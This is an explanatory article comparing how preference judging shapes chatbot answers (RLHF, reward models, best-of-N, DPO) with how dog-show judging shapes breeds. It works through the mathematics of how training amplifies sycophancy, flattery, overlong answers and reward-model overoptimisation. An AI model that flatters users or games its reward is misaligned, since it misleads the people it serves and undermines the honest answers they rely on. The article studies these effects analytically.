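# Exaggeration in AI answers under preference judging, compared with dog-show judging

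## How are chatbot answers and show dogs chosen by comparison?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a neural network that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of existing writing, which makes it fluent but not yet helpful. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer that a computer could maximise, but people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers. So developers show a judge two or more answers to the same question and record which one the judge prefers. This is called preference judging, and it compares answers with each other without measuring them against a fixed scale. Developers use the recorded choices to train chatbots and also to rank them.

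Dog shows rest on a similar choice. A judge inspects and ranks the dogs, and breeders then favour the winners as parents. Critics have long complained that showing drives some breeds to extremes, such as faces too flat for easy breathing. Chatbot users similarly complain that answers are too long, sound more certain than they should, and flatter the person asking. The resemblance is only suggestive until one looks at how each procedure works, particularly how it uses the judge's choice.

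### From one choice to a trained chatbot

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is named after the standard training method, RLHF for short. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and fit a second model to them. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

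Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. The request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones, an effect called Rayleigh scattering. Answer B is a vague remark about light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater, a person who judges AI answers, picks A.

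The record of each comparison holds only the question, the two answers and the winner. Raters often mark how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only which answer won, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. If both answers are wrong, the less wrong one can still win, and a model can still learn from the pair.

The rater's reason is missing too. Answer A presumably won because it contains an explanation, but it is also four words longer than B (23 against 19) and much more assured in tone. A single pair can't show which of these differences mattered. Over many thousands of pairs, chance differences should average out. They will not if raters favour length or confidence for their own sake, or if good answers tend to be longer, in which case length gets some of the credit that belongs to substance.

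The next step turns the recorded choices into a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. Developers usually take a language model and change its last layer so that it outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

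The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training starts from more or less arbitrary scores and adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The sky-blue pair therefore raises A's score and lowers B's.

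Only differences count in this formula. Add 10 to every score and all the predictions stay the same, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. A score therefore has no meaning except beside another score, and no particular value marks an answer as good enough. (The scores may still level off or fall as answers get longer, if raters turned down the very long ones. That depends on the data and not on the formula.)

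In the last step, the language model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. Raters take no part in this step, so their preferences affect it only through the scores.

Developers rarely let the score rise without restraint. They subtract a penalty for straying from the base model, the language model as it stood before preference training (usually one that already follows instructions). Training then tries to maximise

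$$\text{average score} - \frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{distance from the base model}$$

Here β stands for optimisation pressure, so a larger β gives the penalty less weight and makes training favour high scores more strongly. Much of the technical literature, including Lambert, uses β for the weight of the penalty instead, so a larger β there means less optimisation pressure. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often produces text that the base model would almost never produce. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, and training that goes wrong can end in repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of odd characters.

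Developers often repeat this process. Preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so developers collect new pairs as the model changes. Meta, for example, gathered the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Raters in later stages therefore compare answers that earlier raters' choices have already shaped, which makes those answers roughly equivalent to a new generation of puppies.

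### Other uses of the same choices

Developers can also use preferences without the full RLHF procedure. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a question from an unchanged language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. OpenAI reported in *Measuring Goodhart's law* that even N = 4 gave a significant boost in human preference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the same pairs of answers, widening the gap in probability between the winning answer and the losing one relative to the base model. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that, as a side effect, the probability of both answers may fall, with the loser's falling further.

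A serious effort to collect human verdicts costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so many teams instead use a model judge, an AI model that judges answers. Model judges now supply the verdicts in most of the popular datasets for DPO, and researchers also use them to compare finished models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had 12 simulated annotators, running on OpenAI's models, choose between the outputs of two language models on 500 test items per task, and reported how often each model won.

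Public leaderboards rank chatbots by votes or test results. On Arena, a popular leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. Leaderboards don't directly train models, but they give developers who want to rank higher a reason to train for whatever wins votes.

In mathematics, a program can often check which of two answers is correct, so developers can use that check instead of anyone's opinion to choose the preferred answer. Exaggeration is mostly a concern where no such check exists, which includes much of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice, explanations and feedback on their own work.

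### How a dog wins

Dog-show rules differ between countries, and this section describes the American ones. The judge uses a breed standard, a written description of the breed's ideal dog. According to Westminster Kennel Club's *Dog Shows*, the national club for the breed writes the standard and the American Kennel Club (AKC) approves it. A typical standard covers general appearance, movement, temperament, height, weight, coat, eyes, ears, feet and tail. Some standards are very specific, while others leave judges plenty of room for interpretation.

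Conformation shows, which judge a dog's build, are run as knockouts. The American Kennel Club's *The Road to Best in Show* describes the rounds. Dogs of one breed and one sex first compete in classes, such as those for puppies or novices. The class winners compete to become Winners Dog (the best male) or Winners Bitch (the best female), and these two face the established champions for Best of Breed. Each Best of Breed winner competes in one of seven groups, such as hounds, terriers or toys. The seven group winners compete for Best in Show.

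To become a champion, a dog needs fifteen points from at least three judges, with at most five from any one show. Dogs earn points by "defeating other dogs of the same sex and in their ...", according to the American Kennel Club's *Conformation 101*. A show offers more points when more rivals compete.

Judges dislike this description. Elliott Weiss, who became a judge in the early 1990s, told the American Kennel Club that a judge compares each dog with a mental picture of perfection, drawn from the standard, and not with the other dogs. This seems partly right, since a judge in the hound group could hardly choose between a Greyhound and an Afghan Hound without asking how good each is as an example of its own breed. But the judge still has to rank the dogs. Jason Hoke, recalling the toy group at Westminster, told the same interviewer that "in the end, you have to pick one through four", and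 put the time for a decision at two minutes.

Raters, like dog-show judges, work from a written guide, so the two are more alike than the official accounts suggest. Developers give raters long instructions on what to prioritize and how to handle awkward cases. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In both settings, judges interpret a written description of quality and then only rank the candidates present.

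### From the ring to the litter

The stated purpose of a dog show is to evaluate breeding stock. Weiss says he always has to ask himself which of the dogs he would use in a breeding programme. But no rule requires breeders to agree with him, so we would have to measure how closely their choices follow show results.

Ilska, Ryan and Tolhurst (2025), in *Modern pedigree dogs in the United Kingdom Kennel Club*, measured how often winning dogs became parents in 222 British breeds from 1990 to 2021. They identified winners by their Studbook number, which the Kennel Club gives to a dog that wins a qualifying award. Averaged across breeds, about 5% of dogs had a Studbook number, but 48% of litters had at least one parent with one. That figure would have been around 10% if breeders had paired dogs at random, so winners clearly get more than their share of offspring.

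The link is looser than it sounds because a Studbook number can come from field trials, agility or obedience as well as from shows, and in some breeds field trials matter more. Among the ten Labrador Retriever sires with the most offspring, Ilska and colleagues counted six field champions and no show champions. For English Springer Spaniels, they counted nine field champions and no show champions. These counts are hard to reconcile with the statement in VIN's *Popular-Sire Syndrome*, an article from a veterinary information service, that popular sires are show champions in almost all instances. That claim may have been truer of other breeds, places or times.

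Breeds also differ widely. In 87% of Basenji litters, at least one parent has a Studbook number, compared with only 4% of French Bulldog litters. All ten of the current leading French Bulldog sires have or carry coat colours that the breed standard does not accept, and such a colour would disqualify a dog from the show ring. Breeders of French Bulldogs are evidently choosing sires to suit puppy buyers' fashions. The use of award winners for breeding is falling by about 1.6% a year across breeds and by nearly 5% a year in the ten most numerous breeds.

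### Three claims inside one complaint

The complaint that preference judging makes chatbots long-winded, cocksure or fawning runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Judges favour the feature. Of two answers that are otherwise alike, they more often choose the longer, the more confident or the more flattering one.
2. Selection increases the feature. After training on such choices, a chatbot's answers have more of it than the base model's answers had.
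3. The increase goes past what judges or users want, and it continues.

The first can be true while the other two are false. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that to a score difference of only 0.08, compared with 1 in the worked example. Whether such a slight preference noticeably changes the chatbot depends on how strongly the training optimises for reward and on what else the reward model scores. Similarly, ring judges may strongly prefer a certain head, but the breed will not change much if most breeders choose sires by coat colour or health tests.

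Selection can also increase a feature without doing harm. If a base model's answers are too curt, training should make them longer. If they stop growing at about the length readers find useful, the second claim holds and the third fails. Answers can lengthen even when judges don't value length itself, because judges prefer fuller explanations, which take more words.

The third claim has two parts, exaggeration and escalation. A feature is exaggerated when it has grown past the point where more of it serves the purpose of the judging. Exaggeration escalates when it keeps growing from one round of selection to the next. A chatbot could exaggerate without escalating if it overshot in one round and then stayed at that level.

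To detect exaggeration, researchers need a measure other than the score that training raises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judgement. Training optimized answers against the first model, and the experimenters used the second to see when a rising score stopped meaning better answers. To detect escalation, researchers also need measurements from several rounds in a row, because after one round they can't tell a single jump from the start of a long climb.

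## Does ring judging exaggerate breed features?

A breed can become extreme without any judge wanting an extreme dog. It is enough that judges tend to pick the dog with slightly more of some feature than its neighbours, and that the breed standard sets no upper limit. The American standard for the Borzoi, a tall Russian hound, gives a minimum height at the shoulder (28 inches for males, 26 for females) but no maximum. The proposed mechanism would work on it like this:

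1. Several Borzoi stand in line, all above the minimum. The tallest catches the judge's eye and wins.
2. Breeders choose the winner as a parent more often than its rivals.
3. Tall parents tend to have tall puppies, so the next generation is slightly taller on average.
4. At a later show, the height that once stood out looks ordinary, and a still taller dog wins.
5. Judges and breeders get used to the new height and read the standard as if it described it. Eventually the breed club may rewrite the standard to match.

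Show judging could push Borzois toward a height of 34 inches even if no judge thinks that height is ideal, as long as each judge prefers the taller of the dogs present. Johnson (2025), a judge, writes in *The Truth about Dog Shows* that the sorting starts with the first dog in the ring and continues by comparing each dog with the next.

Some Borzoi people think ring judging has already exaggerated their breed's height. In *Question of the Week*, Zaphiris asked readers of a dog-show magazine what judges fail to understand about their breeds. Karen Staudt-Cartabona, who mentors others on the Borzoi, replied that the master breeders of an earlier generation wanted no female over 29 inches and no male over 32. She put today's average female at 30 inches. She thinks that dogs near the minimum height "could never win today" and that judges keep pushing size upward by rewarding taller dogs. The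 breed club also raised the minimum height in 1972.

Jerold Bell, a vet and expert in canine genetics, argues in Tufts Your Dog's *Reining in Standards When It Comes to Judging at Dog Shows* that ring judging exaggerates breed features. He says a taller dog "looks splashier in the ring", and that some judges also treat more wrinkles or more sharply bent hind legs as better. His main example is the Labrador Retriever, which should be 22 to 24 inches tall but now sometimes reaches 27. Bell warns that the extra size can bring more hip dysplasia (badly fitting hip joints) and other bone and muscle disease. He also describes Shar Peis and Basset Hounds with skin so loose that it starts to drag on the floor. He wants breed clubs to tell judges to reward moderation, and he objects to changing a breed's standard to match how the dogs now look.

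Unlike the Borzoi, the Labrador has a written upper limit. If Bell is right, such a limit doesn't help much when judges fail to apply it, but he gives no measurements from a sample of dogs. Britain's most-used Labrador sires include no show champions, so ring judging may be changing the show lines without much affecting the breed as a whole.

### Complaints from the ring

Many people who show dogs agree that judges reward extremes. In Showsight's *What's the Main Thing Judges Overlook While Judging Your Breed?* (2017), Emily Kerridge complained of an "epidemic" of wins for Pharaoh Hounds with overlong bodies and overbent hind legs. She wrote that judges overlook correctly built ones because they aren't flashy. An anonymous contributor accused judges of forcing Miniature Pinscher breeders to select for a high-stepping hackney gait to win.

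Judges blame exhibitors too. Kathleen Kolbert told Zaphiris that Yorkshire Terriers now appear in the ring with round "baby doll" heads and very short muzzles, although the standard describes a small, rather flat head. When she questions this as a judge, exhibitors tell her they like it.

Sandy Harris described how a breed can change even if judges don't favour the new feature. In a breed with few entries, a breeder can enter a whole litter so that there are enough rivals to make a win worth more points. The judge then chooses among dogs that all share the same faults. Some become champions, their owners advertise them, and other breeders breed from them. Dogs that fit the standard begin to look out of place. Harris mainly blamed the breeders, since judges can only choose among the dogs that are entered.

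These are opinions, and the magazines invited complaints by asking what judges get wrong. The complaints also differ in direction. Denise Borton told Zaphiris that far too many Bullmastiffs exceed the limits for height and weight, while Pam Osborne told Showsight that Bullmastiffs are too small. Another contributor objected to tiny Border Collies. Some wanted more of their breed's defining feature. Barbara Casey, who thinks judges aren't strict enough, set no limit when she wrote of the Scottish Terrier's low body, "the lower, the better".

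Judges' tastes also differ. Showsight's *Psychology of Dog Show Judging* describes an onlooker correctly predicting that a judge who bred Parson Russell Terriers would choose the longer-necked of two good females. If one judge likes long necks and another likes short ones, their choices partly cancel out, so judging should change a breed's features only where many judges share a preference.

### Do winners have more of the feature?

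A direct test would measure some breed feature, such as height or muzzle length, in every dog in a class and compare winners with losers. No such study is easy to find. Two studies come fairly close, but one looked at sex and the other at body fat.

Wilson, Kasbarian and colleagues (*Battle of the Sexes in Best of Breed*, 2018) gathered results from 18 Sydney shows for a selection of toy and giant breeds. Males made up 48.4% of 1,080 entries but won 62.8% of the 137 Best of Breed titles. Judges may favour males because they are bigger. It may also be that the standards describe a male as the ideal, that handlers present males more favourably, or that breeders leave their best females at home. Males won 65.5% of the titles in toy breeds and 58.5% in giant breeds, and only the toy result was statistically significant. Some dogs won repeatedly (the 86 male wins may have gone to as few as 41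 dogs), so a few very successful males could account for part of the gap.

In *Overweight in Swedish show dogs*, Lindåse, Feltenmark and colleagues (2021) scored the body fat of 120 dogs of six breeds at a large Swedish show. They classed 38 as overweight, 37 of them only slightly. Overweight and lean dogs won awards at similar rates, which is some evidence against judges generally preferring sturdier dogs. However, the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect, and extra fat is not a feature breeders try to produce.

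Another approach is to compare show dogs with dogs of the same breed selected for other purposes. Megens, in *When Looks Go Before Health*, describes how German Shepherds split over about a century into a show line with a steeply sloping back and sharply bent hindquarters, and a working line with a straighter back. This fits the mechanism well, although Megens gives no measurements. *Breeding Selection for U.S. Siberian Huskies Has Altered Genes Regulating Metabolism, Endurance* reports that show dogs measured consistently smaller in height, length and width than pet or sled dogs. So if ring judges prefer larger dogs, they don't do so in every breed.

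### A century of St Bernard skulls

The St Bernard is the best measured case of long-term change. The dogs at the St Bernard hospice in Switzerland were medium-sized, fairly light working animals that varied a good deal in appearance. From the late nineteenth century, breeders produced heavier dogs with massive heads, short snouts and a pronounced step between snout and forehead.

Drake and Klingenberg (2008), in *The pace of morphological change*, studied skulls of purebred St Bernards spanning nearly 120 years. They used geometric morphometrics, which compares the arrangement of landmarks on each skull, to test whether skull shape changed over time. The skulls became broader, and the palate and upper jaw tilted relative to the rest of the skull. Both changes matched features that the breed standard presented as desirable. The change in shape was roughly linear over the whole period and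 appeared to be continuing. Skull size showed no consistent trend, so growth in overall size could not explain the change in shape.

*Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs* (Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra, 2018) used simpler measurements from 12 kinds of dog, including 72 St Bernards that died between 1885 and 2012. Its rates imply that the St Bernard's palate became about 6% wider and its skull about 9% higher over those 127 years. The date accounted for only 12% and 14% of the variation in these two measurements, so individual dogs still differed a great deal. Drake and Klingenberg had used some of the same skulls, so the two studies are not fully independent.

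None of the other 11 kinds of dog showed a statistically significant change. They included Bull Terriers and Newfoundlands, whose heads had reportedly changed markedly. The samples were small (17 Bull Terriers and 8 Newfoundlands), so real changes could easily have gone undetected. The Newfoundlands were also Swiss, whereas the breeders who had selected for a domed skull were English.

Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra also measured 27 wild wolves from around Saint Petersburg. By their figures, the wolves' skulls became about 7% shorter between 1959 and 2015, with no judges or breeders involved. A changing skull is therefore weak evidence of selection by judges. The St Bernard case is more persuasive because the change followed the direction described in the standard for more than a century.

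Even so, neither study recorded which dogs had won shows. A breeder who never entered a show could have selected for the same head after reading the same standard. The heads would also match the standard if the club had rewritten it to describe the dogs its members already owned. A head that has moved steadily towards the written ideal hasn't necessarily moved past it, so calling the change an exaggeration requires some other measure of what is good for the dog.

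### Short faces and breathing

Breathing is one measure of whether a breed feature has become too exaggerated. Short-skulled dogs often suffer from brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), in which soft tissue blocks the airway. If shows exist to evaluate breeding stock, a face too short for the dog to breathe easily is too exaggerated.

For *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 898 dogs from 14 breeds. They listened to each dog's throat with a stethoscope before and after a three-minute run and graded its breathing from 0 (no abnormal noise) to 3 (unable to exercise, or in distress). They also divided muzzle length by the length of the skull behind it. Dogs with relatively shorter muzzles were more likely to have BOAS. In *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, Packer, Hendricks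 and colleagues (2015) had also found this across breeds.

The link is weak, however. Relative muzzle length explained only about 16% of the variation in whether a dog had any abnormal noise, and 20% when combined with nostril width and body condition. King Charles Spaniels have almost no muzzle (about 5% of skull length), yet 40% of them got grade 0, compared with only 11% of Pekingese, another extremely flat-faced breed.

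Muzzle length is even less informative within the most popular flat-faced breeds. Among Pugs, French Bulldogs and Bulldogs, *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* reports a weak association between muzzle length and BOAS in only one breed. Muzzle length varied little within each breed, which left little difference to study. Among Boston Terriers, by contrast, Tomlinson and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.15 in dogs with clear breathing and 0.12 in the others.

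Short faces can therefore harm dogs, and some breeds' faces are probably already shorter than any good purpose requires. But these studies examined dogs at one point in time, so they can't show when the faces became short or whether judges, breeders or pet buyers were responsible.

### Buyers, sires and chance

In the flat-faced breeds, pet buyers now seem to have more influence than judges. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits in Bulldogs*, found that, of recent British dogs, 94.7% of French Bulldogs, 72% of Pugs and 59.6% of Bulldogs had no show winner among their parents or grandparents. More than half of the French Bulldogs also had non-standard colours.

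Ilska and colleagues also found that the odds of clinically significant BOAS were 1.9 to 3.6 times higher in dogs with non-standard colours than in dogs with standard colours, depending on the breed. If current show breeding were the main cause of the disease, one would expect higher odds in dogs with standard colours. However, owners volunteered their dogs for testing, and few of the tested dogs had non-standard colours. Two of the three authors work for the Royal Kennel Club, the British body that registers pedigree dogs and runs the Crufts show.

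Data on two generations of ancestors can't show who first bred the dogs to have short faces. Some of the gene variants behind the short skull are now nearly universal in these breeds, so even a breeder who ignores shows starts with flat-faced dogs. Vets and owners were describing the breathing trouble by about 1900, long before the surge in popularity that began around 2000. Shows may have helped create the flat face, and demand from pet buyers may then have greatly increased the number of affected dogs without making each dog more extreme.

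Demand from buyers can also exaggerate a feature. Megens blames the shrinking of some toy breeds on demand for dogs small enough to suit an owner's lifestyle or fit in a handbag. Some of the variety among dogs is also older than dog shows. According to Natural History Museum Bern's *Domestic dogs*, a study of 643 dog and wolf skulls found that skull shape already varied widely thousands of years before the Victorian kennel clubs.

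The effect of popular sires is harder to separate from the effect of judging, because winning a show is one way for a sire to become popular. Wilson and colleagues note that in some breeds, breeders use as few as a third of the available registered males. A heavily used sire passes on whatever he carries, including features that no judge considered. If he has an unusually heavy head, the breed's heads may get heavier even though breeders chose him for his gait.

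Small populations make such accidents matter more. When only a few dogs have puppies, a feature can become common by luck, which geneticists call drift. But drift has no preferred direction. It could explain a sudden change in a rare breed much more easily than a century of movement towards the St Bernard standard. (All the St Bernard skulls in the later study came from Swiss kennels, some from the same kennel, so even that trend may owe something to a few families.)

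### The breeders' defence

Kennel clubs defend shows by pointing to the breed standard, as the American Kennel Club does in *How does a dog win a dog show*. Even when judges rank dogs against each other, a clear standard could affect which dog comes first. If the standard describes a moderate dog, the most extreme dog in the lineup should lose.

Many standards do include such limits. The Whippet standard describes a natural arch over the loin that is "not too accentuated", and the Dandie Dinmont Terrier standard specifies only a slight downward curve in the back. Although judging otherwise only ranks the dogs, some standards disqualify any dog above a fixed height, which judges can check with a measuring frame called a wicket.

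A standard can also help correct a breed that has drifted from it. Dog people call a fault that keeps returning the "drag of the breed". Vicki DeGruy told Zaphiris that many Chows are too long in the body when they should be square. The American Kennel Club's *Beware the Drag of the Breed* also warns against assuming that more hair makes a better Poodle, and says that coat texture matters more than length. Johnson expects fads to correct themselves, because each fashion replaces the last while the classic type stays in style. Where that is true, a breed would swing back and forth without becoming steadily more extreme.

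These restraints depend on people using them. Mike Macbeth complained to Zaphiris that judges often reward Dandie Dinmonts with far too deep a dip behind the shoulder, despite the word "slight" in the standard. Lindley Henson said that owners of the Petit Basset Griffon Vendéen, a small French hound, won't ask for the wicket on each other's dogs, so judges need to ask for it themselves. The British club revised the standards for Bulldogs, French Bulldogs and Pugs in 2009 to discourage exaggeration, but Ilska and colleagues say the effect on these breeds as a whole remains unclear.

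Show breeders test their dogs' breathing more than other breeders do. Owners had tested only 0.2% to 0.3% of dogs with no show winners among their parents and grandparents, depending on the breed. Where every parent and grandparent had won, owners had tested 10% of Bulldogs and about 19% of French Bulldogs and Pugs.

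## How does a slight preference become a large change, and when does it stop?

A slight preference for taller dogs needs many generations to change a breed, but a slight preference among raters can change a chatbot greatly in a single round of training. If raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, training keeps moving probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones even after 60% of the answers flatter. How far it goes depends largely on the optimisation pressure β.

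Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the size of the change. They begin with the usual training goal, which is to maximise the average score minus 1/β times the distance from the base model. The probabilities that achieve this maximum follow an exact formula:

$$\text{new probability} = \frac{\text{base probability} \times e^{\beta r}}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward, its score from the reward model. $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training in effect weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, which rises steeply with $r$.

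### From 20% to 94%

Suppose that 20% of a base model's answers to a question flatter the user, that raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 60% of the time, and that nothing else affects the reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, flattering answers then score higher than plain ones by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. A flattering answer gets $1.5^{\beta}$ times the weight of a plain one, which is 1.5 times at β = 1 and 2.25 times at β = 2.

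The base model's odds of flattering are 20 to 80, or 0.25. At β = 5 training multiplies them by about 7.6, which gives odds of 1.9, or 65%. The same calculation for other values gives these shares of flattering answers:

| β | Raters prefer flattery 60% of the time | Raters prefer flattery 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 21% |
| 5 | 65% | 27% |
| 10 | 94% | 36% |
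| 50 | over 99% | 93% |

A weaker preference slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. With a 52% preference, β has to be about five times as large to have the same effect.

Raters may also reward other qualities, such as accuracy. If flattering answers are just as accurate as plain ones, rewarding accuracy raises the average weight of both groups by the same factor, and the figures in the table don't change. If flattering answers are less accurate, the reward they lose for accuracy can outweigh the bonus for flattery, and training makes flattery rarer.

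A β of 10 is within the range used in published work. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used DPO with a penalty weight of 0.1 (β = 10) to train a model on its own verdicts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a penalty weight of 0.0001 (β = 10,000). When the penalty is that weak, the number of training steps probably limits the change more than the penalty does.

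### Which features grow

The worked example has only two kinds of answer, but the result of Shapira and colleagues covers any measurable feature. Let g be the amount of the feature in an answer. It could be the length in words, or simply 1 if the answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of g:

$$\text{change in average } g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

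The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. A feature grows exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that the base model's answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights.

At β = 1 in the worked example, plain answers have weight 1 and flattering ones 1.5, so the average weight Z is 1.1. The average of flattery times weight is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and the product of the two averages is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. The covariance is the difference, 0.08, and dividing it by Z gives 0.073. Adding this to the original share of 0.2 gives 0.273, or 27%, as in the table.

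When β is small, the formula simplifies to β times the covariance of the feature with the reward itself. For flattery, this covariance is the share of flattering answers, times the share of plain ones, times the difference in their average reward. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.41, or 6.5 percentage points for each unit of β. If the base model never flatters, or always does, the product is zero and training changes nothing, just as breeders can't change a trait that doesn't vary among their dogs.

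At larger β, a few extreme answers can matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers are clumsy and score 0.5 below the plain ones, while the rest are charming and score 2 above them. The average flattering answer then scores lower than a plain one, and gentle training at β = 0.2 reduces flattery slightly, from 20% to 19%. At β = 1, the charming answers gain enough weight to raise flattery to 24%, and at β = 2 it reaches 59%. A developer who tested only β = 0.2 would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce flattery too.

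### Picking the best of sixteen

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, but it can increase a feature even more abruptly. Suppose that 20% of the model's answers are flattering, that the reward depends only on flattery, and that a developer draws 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chosen answer will be flattering if any of the 16 are. The chance that none are is $0.8^{16}$, or just under 3%, so the chosen answer flatters about 97% of the time.

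Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a 50.1% preference has the same effect as a 90% one, as long as the reward model has learned the preference correctly.

This is an extreme case, because real rewards depend on many things. Suppose the reward also depends on the answer's quality, which is unrelated to flattery and adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. With the same 60% preference, best-of-16 then raises flattery from 20% to only 33%, because the highest-quality answer usually wins and flattery changes the result only when the top answers are close in quality.

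For the general case, Shapira and colleagues use each answer's rank. Let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than this one, so that the top answer has U = 1. If no two answers tie, the average of g changes by

$$N \times \mathrm{Cov}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

With N = 16, $U^{15}$ is 0.86 for an answer better than 99% of the others and 0.00003 for a median answer, so the features of the very top answers are almost the only ones that matter.

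### What the raters must prefer

Shapira and colleagues also asked which rater preferences make the reward model favour flattery. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer matter, since other pairs don't compare the two groups. Raters prefer the agreeing answer with certain odds in each of these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average logarithm of those odds equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

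A majority preference for flattery is therefore not enough to make training increase it. Suppose raters prefer flattery 60% of the time against nine in ten plain answers, but the tenth corrects the user so well that raters choose it over flattery 99% of the time. Raters still choose flattery in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, and training at β = 1 cuts flattery from 20% to about 2%. A few excellent corrections can keep training from increasing flattery even when raters generally prefer it, as long as the base model can write such corrections.

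The theorems rest on some idealised assumptions:

- The developer has unlimited preference data, and the reward model can represent any pattern in it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices badly, the result about raters still holds when their bias is large compared with the error.
- Training finds the exact optimum. Real training only approximates it, and a language model can't change its answers to one question without affecting its answers to others.
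- The reward model and the base model stay the same throughout, so the theorems describe a single round.

The best-of-N formula holds without the assumption about training because it describes the sampling exactly. In experiments with best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues found that the difference in average reward correctly predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

### The same formula in breeding

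Population geneticists have a very similar formula. George Price derived it around 1970, to describe how selection changes the average of any trait. If offspring resemble their parents on average, then

$$\text{change in average } z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is the trait, such as height; w is an animal's number of offspring; and $\bar{w}$ is the average of w. The population gets taller if taller animals have more offspring. Replacing animals with answers and w with $e^{\beta r}$ gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues.

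Price's full equation has a second term, for the average difference between parents and their offspring. Animal breeders usually handle that difference with a simpler rule, the breeder's equation:

$$\text{response} = \text{heritability} \times \text{selection differential}$$

The selection differential is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences. Suppose Borzoi females average 30 inches, breeders choose parents an inch taller than average for their sex, and heritability is 0.5. The next generation of females will average 30.5 inches. If nothing else changed, the average would reach 34 inches after eight generations.

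In the idealised theory, training loses nothing in this way, so its heritability is 1. In the worked example at β = 1, the weights favour flattery by 7 percentage points, and the trained model flatters 7 points more often.

### Preferences with a peak

In the worked example, flattery grows more slowly once few plain answers are left. Shapira and colleagues show that, at any stage of training, a feature's growth rate is the covariance between the feature and the reward across the current model's answers. For flattery, the rate starts at 6.5 points per unit of β, rises to about 10 when half the answers flatter, and falls to 2.5 when 94% do. Animal breeders reach a similar limit when selection has used up the inherited variation in a trait.

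Length has no such ceiling, because a longer answer is always possible. Whether it keeps growing depends on what raters want. Suppose the base model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50 and a normal distribution, and consider two groups of raters:

- One group always wants more. Each extra word adds 0.01 to the reward, so an answer 40 words longer wins 60% of the time.
- The other group thinks 300 words is ideal. At 200 words an extra word is worth the same 0.01 to them, but the benefit shrinks as answers get longer, and beyond 300 words extra length lowers the reward.

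If each reward model learns its group's preference correctly, training gives these average lengths:

| β | Raters who always want more | Raters who want 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 words | 220 words |
| 5 | 325 words | 256 words |
| 10 | 450 words | 271 words |
| 40 | 1,200 words | 291 words |

If the preference peaks at a length of 300, more optimisation pressure (a higher β) brings the average length closer to 300 but never past it. Without a peak, the length grows in proportion to β.

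Raters who always want longer answers can be almost impossible to tell apart from raters whose preference reverses past a certain length. Suppose both groups see only answers between 150 and 250 words. Each group prefers 250 words to 150 words 73% of the time. Between 200 and 250 words, the first group chooses the longer answer 62% of the time and the second chooses it 59% of the time. A developer would need roughly a thousand comparisons of 200-word and 250-word answers to notice the difference, and would then learn only that the second group's preference gets weaker, not that it later reverses. But between 300 and 500 words, the first group picks the longer answer 88% of the time and the second picks it only 12% of the time.

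A reward model trained on data in which longer answers win may continue the trend and score a 500-word answer above a 300-word one. Ring judges' choices could likewise give the false impression that taller is always better, because a judge who thinks 32 inches is ideal for a Borzoi will still choose the tallest from a line of dogs between 29 and 31 inches.

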